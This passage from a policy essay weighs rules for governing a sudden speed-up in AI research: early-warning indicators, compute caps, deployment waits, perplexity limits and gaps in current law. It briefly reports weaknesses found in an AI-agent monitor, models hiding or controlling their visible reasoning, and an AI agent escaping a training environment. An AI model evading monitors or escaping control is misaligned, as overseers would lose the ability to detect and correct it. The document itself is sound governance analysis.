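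The February survey may have understated what AI could do, and the Slack polls probably overstated it. Better wording would reduce both errors, but a company that asked the same people the same question every month would learn more from how the answers changed than from any single answer.

Reports also come out late. METR published its review of the February report in May, and Anthropic's August report covered models going back to February. The time horizon METR measures has been doubling every 3.6 months, so after a three-month delay the best models can probably do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the models in the report could.

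Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Bot Mutiny reports that a three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. A monitor that reports no problems may be missing them, so someone has to test it regularly with planted problems to know whether it works.

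Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If AI agents did most of a company's research this way, employees would see the results but might not know how the agents had reached them, or whether the agents had also worked on something else.

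### Readings that should prompt action

The thresholds below are rough judgements. They are low enough to leave some time to respond, so some will probably produce false alarms.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that should prompt action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, including unreleased models | About 2 times the old pace at Anthropic | 3 times at one company, or 2 times at a second | Repeat the assessment monthly and prepare to use emergency plans |
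| Whole research projects that AI completes alone | Unpublished | Half of all projects | Measure how long the rest spend waiting for people |
| Chips moved from customers to research | Unpublished | A quarter of the capacity that serves customers, within a month | Ask the company what its newest model can do |
| Lead of the best internal model over the best released one | Unpublished | 14 points on Epoch's index, a year of progress at the recent rate | Give outside evaluators access to the internal model |
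| What the company discloses | Most of METR's key evidence redacted | The company stops reporting a figure or cancels a check | Treat the last known reading as a minimum |

One alarming sign may have an ordinary explanation. A company might move chips to research because customers are leaving, or hold back its best model because it is expensive to run. An ordinary explanation is much harder to find if the company does both and reports faster research progress in the same quarter.

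Planners outside the companies can track only some of the items in this table today. Until they can see more, they could watch for indirect signs, such as new warnings to investors, sudden limits on customers' use of existing models, or results that no released model could have produced.

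## Choosing rules that would hold during a jump

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it before the change is over. During a jump, governments and companies would mostly have to rely on powers and agreements they already had, so how quickly a rule takes effect matters as much as what it requires.

### Why a jump is hard to govern

Laws take a long time to make. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Even describing the problem takes time. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, announced an update between annual editions of the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support. Reasoning models were new when the first edition came out, and by the time of the update millions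 of people used them every day.

It is also hard to know when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and governments that wait for better evidence may be unprepared. In a jump, the time between the first good evidence and the end of the change might be only a few weeks. A partial solution is to pass a rule early but have it apply only once a chosen measurement reaches a set level. Legislators then have to agree that reaching that level would be alarming, but they can disagree about whether it will happen.

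Companies are afraid of stopping alone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Many people inside the companies would like a shared rule. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast AI advances.

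Finally, a lead of a few months matters more when progress speeds up. At the recent pace, a three-month lead is 3.5 points on Epoch's index, which customers might hardly notice. If the leader and its rival both speed up tenfold and stay three months apart, the gap grows to 35 points, or 30 months of progress at the recent pace. The leader would then have more to lose by stopping, and the rival would have more reason to steal the leader's methods or skip safety tests.

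### Three years of progress in four months

A test case makes it easier to compare rules. Suppose one company's research suddenly becomes nine times as fast, so the company makes three years of progress in four months. Over those months, its best model gains 42 points on Epoch's index, or 10.5 a month instead of slightly over one. This change is too small to meet AI Impacts' cut-off for a jump, but a rule that is too slow for this case would also be too slow for a larger one.

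The delays below are rough estimates. The last column shows how much of the 36 months of progress the company makes before the rule has any effect.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has to know | Delay | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Public alarm | Legislators | A year or more | 36 months |
| Quarterly reports | The end of a quarter | A regulator | 75 days on average | 22 months |
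| Company safety threshold | The company's monthly tests | The company's leaders | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| Auditors inside the company | What the auditors see | The auditors and a regulator | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 months |
| Limit on the speed of growth | Test scores | The company and an outside checker | 16 days | 5 months |
| Limit on computing power | Nothing, since it always applies | An auditor | None | None |
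| Pause negotiated from scratch | A deal between rivals | Companies and governments | Months to years | Most or all |

A bill now before California's legislature shows how fast legislators would have to act. A state senator introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill's limits would apply from 1 April 2027. If the jump had begun the day the bill was introduced, the limits would have started 114 days later, after nearly 34 of the 36 months of progress, even if the bill had passed without delay.

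Quarterly reports would be too slow. A jump that starts on a random day begins, on average, 45 days before the end of a quarter, and the company might need another 30 days to write its report. That report would cover less than half of the jump. A rule requiring the company to notify a regulator within three days of passing a set level would be much more useful.

A company that sets its own threshold and decides in advance what to do can act on the day it crosses that threshold. But the company also decides whether it has crossed it, and has strong commercial reasons to conclude that it hasn't. The public learned of METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold after 113 days. In the test case, 33 months of progress would happen in that time.

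Outside auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they need to be inside the company before the jump starts. METR published its assessment 85 days after its staff arrived at Anthropic. In the test case, 25 months' worth of progress would happen in that time. Auditors who already knew the company and its data could probably raise the alarm within a few weeks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so auditors would also need the right to report their findings to a regulator without the company's permission, and the regulator would need the power to act on them.

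### Limits that apply from the start

A standing limit on the speed of growth needs no new decision once the jump begins. Suppose the limit is 28 points a year on Epoch's index, twice the recent rate. The 42-point gain would then take 18 months instead of four. But growth is hard to measure quickly. A model is a clear surprise only when it is about five points above the trend, which takes 16 days in the test case, assuming there is always a new model to test. If the company finishes only one model a month, the delay could be twice as long. A training run can also produce a bigger gain than anybody expected, so the rule has to cover models that break the limit. The company might have to lock such a model away, or only stop using it for research until the limit catches up.

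A limit on computing power avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the jump. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most a fixed share of their computing power to make AI more capable, and the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

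The test case gives a similar figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for this kind of research. Lowering that to 15% cuts the numbers of AI researchers and experiments to a little under a quarter of what they were. If progress falls in proportion, research runs at about 2.1 times the old pace instead of nine times, and the three years of progress take 17 months. But better software gets more research out of the same chips, so the cap would have to keep falling to hold the pace steady.

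Anthropic has chosen a third kind of limit, a wait before a new model may help build the next one. As Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, the company has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while its chief executive proposes 60 to 90 days in law. Suppose the jump consists of six rounds of self-improvement, each of which takes 20 days and brings six months of progress. If the company has to wait before every round, the whole jump takes as follows:

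| Wait before each round | Length of the jump |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| 14 days | 7 months |
| 60 days | 16 months |
| 90 days | 22 months |

The wait sets a legal minimum for the generation time. It would have less effect if the company kept working with older models in the meantime, or if it made fewer but larger improvements. To address one way around the wait, SB 27 counts from the last change to the model's parameters, so a company that keeps updating a model has to keep waiting. During the wait, the company may still test the model, serve customers with it and use it for security.

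elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps but think that a combination would be best if politics allowed it, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits. In the test case, combining them would also make evasion harder. A company that secretly ran twice as many AI researchers as allowed would still have to wait between rounds.

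All of these limits depend on knowing how the chips are being used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this applies even to a wait, since a company could break it on unmonitored chips. He proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports.

A pause is the strongest measure and needs the most preparation. In the test case, a company that stopped alone for a month would give up as much progress as it used to make in nine months, so it would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. If they had agreed in advance on the trigger and the inspections, they might all stop within a few weeks. They would also have to agree on how the pause ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a mistake to stop AI progress and then resume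 it in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising, but warns that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

### What Chan and his co-authors recommend

The most prominent set of recommendations is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan and 21 others published on 28 September 2026. The 22 include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

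Their argument starts from Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Only thousands of people do AI research today, and AI could add the equivalent of millions more. 董 gives more of the calculation in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that each doubling of research effort has brought about 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency. If full automation gave similar returns, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

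They do not treat an intelligence explosion as certain, and they list several things that could prevent one, including a shortage of computing power and slow training runs (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They want governments to act now because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

The first group of recommendations is about finding out what is happening. Governments should place auditors inside leading AI companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their research spending. Companies should also report whether AI helps make high-stakes research decisions.

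The second group would give governments ways to steer or slow an intelligence explosion. It includes safety requirements for continuing development, a limit on how fast capabilities can grow, and the ability to shut down dangerous experiments. Companies would do AI research in secure environments cut off from other networks. Governments would negotiate agreements to slow down together if necessary, and develop the tools to verify those agreements ahead of time. They would also make clear how deterrence would work, so that a state that feared a rival's lead did not start a war by mistake.

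The third group prepares the rest of society. AI systems should follow the law, and citizens and branches of government should be able to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Governments should also have emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological incidents, mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI.

The reporting recommendations fit Chan and his co-authors' own scenario better than they fit the test case. If the pace rises tenfold at a steady rate over 18 months, each quarterly report will show it about 47% higher than the last, and a regulator would have a good chance of noticing by the second or third report. If the pace suddenly rises ninefold, only the standing limits are likely to work. Governments that cannot tell whether to expect a steady or a sudden rise need both reporting and standing limits.

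### OpenAI's proposal to limit ability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do.

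Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, when it has learned only to guess the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually give the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better:

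perplexity = e^loss

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the first models that solved open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. A limit based on perplexity would also account for software improvements, which a limit on the size of training runs misses. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

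That range may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If companies set a limit at 0.70 and then spent a year negotiating how to check it, they might reach the limit before they agreed.

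Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen if one broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

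His comparison of two OpenAI models is strong evidence for the first drawback. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that difference is about a year of progress. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through later training, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

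Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI. If two models have the same total loss of 80 on a passage, but one company divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.62. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, since companies could divide by the number of letters instead. An independent body could also test every company's models on the same secret set of texts.

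Loss would be more useful as one of several triggers. If either a low loss or a high score on tests of finished models could trigger the limit, a company would have to distort both to avoid it. Pachocki's proposal allows for this because it refers to perplexity "and other measurements".

### The law on models used only inside a company

Most AI law applies when a company sells a model or offers it to the public, but the whole test case could take place before any release.

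California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering it. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Very fast progress is not in itself an incident, so a company could go through the test case without having to report it until the next summary. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days.

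SB 53 also covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, and many took far fewer, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the world's best models may therefore fall outside the law, although it also counts computation used in later training. As software improves, a fixed threshold will miss more of the best models.

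The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only for AI research could therefore argue that most of its duties under the Act had not begun. A voluntary code of practice goes further and includes a commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life.

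China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they would not apply to a model that a company kept secret. General laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply, but they do not limit how fast a company may improve its AI.

Two proposals, neither yet law, would close much of this gap. California's SB 27 would cap computing power for AI research and require a wait before internal use. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one model with over 10²⁵ operations. Spending is a better test than the size of a single training run, because a company cannot reduce its spending by making its software more efficient. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes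 five principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before internal use.

### Objections

Limits could protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race when he called for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf's objection is a good reason to let legislators and independent regulators set the limits, but a weaker reason to have none. A limit on speed preserves the leader's advantage, whereas a cap on ability lets rivals catch up while the leader waits. Exempting small developers, as SB 27 does, would help newcomers.

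Companies may cheat, especially if the rules cost them billions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, accept that basic audits would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger ones could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap on research could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. That would weaken the cap but still leave research far below the 64% in their example.

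Another worry is that limits in one country would let others overtake it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but less so if its companies can make the same discoveries themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warns that if a rule restricts only finished models, the company keeps accumulating better methods, which anyone who steals them can use at once. Limits on research would reduce this risk more than limits on models.

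Another objection is that a jump may never come. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a split among experts. Some see the first stage of an intelligence explosion, while others compare AI's role in research to that of better programming languages. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. They have a strong case for putting resilience first when money is short, because it helps whether or not a jump comes. For example, a hospital that can run without its computers is better able to withstand a cyberattack, whether by a person or a superintelligence.

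But resilience cannot replace limits in a jump, because much of it takes years to build. It also works better against some dangers than others. Spare vaccine factories would help in a pandemic but would not stop a company from using a decisive lead to take power. Standing limits can impose little burden if no jump comes. A speed limit of 28 points a year does not restrict a company that is improving by 14. A 15% cap on research computing power is much more of a burden because it applies at every pace, so the case for it depends more on how likely a jump is.

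Luuk would restrict what AI systems may do and know instead of how intelligent they are. In his simulations of digital work, a highly capable researcher was 77 times as fast as one that chose almost at random, but only 18 times as fast once some steps needed official approval. Companies could apply this to AI research by requiring a person to approve every large training run. But his argument is weakest for digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. The people approving the runs would also have to check them more carefully than many code reviewers check code now.

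Gradual progress can outrun safeguards too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which widens whenever AI's abilities grow faster than control does. Suppose both start at 100 on a common scale, and abilities grow by 10% a year while control grows by 5%. After ten years they are at 259 and 163, although neither ever jumped. No such scale exists, as the paper points out, and a wider gap does not prove that control has failed. But a rule triggered only by sudden acceleration would miss a gap that widened gradually. Requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each increase in ability, as Altman and Brockman suggest, would cover both sudden and gradual progress.

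### What has to be ready beforehand

Some preparations take longer than the test case, so they are of little use unless finished before it starts. The times below are rough judgements.

| Preparation | Time needed | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| A record of each company's normal pace | 6–12 months | Nobody can recognise a ninefold speed-up without knowing the earlier speed |
| Auditors with security clearance and working access | 3–9 months | New auditors would spend most of the jump learning where the data are |
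| Legal power to stop a training run or experiment | A year or more | A regulator without it can only ask |
| Tools to verify how rivals use their chips | A year or more | No company will stop on trust |
| Secure places to do automated research | 1–2 years | A stolen model cannot be recovered |

Forethought recommends putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI takes over AI research. Each company could begin by deciding which tasks its AI systems may never do without a person's approval, and building a way to stop every copy at once. It would need to test this shutdown method regularly, since an untested one may fail when thousands of agents are running.

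Governments need emergency plans for the effects of a jump as well as for the jump itself. RAND's recommended strategy of keeping options open, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, includes "break-glass" plans for crises, technology to verify agreements, and better information for decision-makers. A break-glass plan should specify who is in charge and what that person may do in the first day. For a cyberattack on the power grid, it might list the engineers who can run each station by hand. For mass unemployment, it might increase benefits automatically once job losses pass a set level, without the need for a new law.

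Officials can look for gaps in these plans before they need them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), provides scenarios for stress-testing policy, and officials across the government have already used earlier versions this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people should start early on designing institutions for entirely new questions, such as how to handle property claims in space.

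A rehearsal would be a good test of these rules. A regulator could send a false alarm to an AI company and the responsible ministry on a Friday evening, then measure how long it takes until someone with the authority to stop a training run is ready to do so. In the test case, waiting until Monday morning would allow more progress than three weeks did before the jump.
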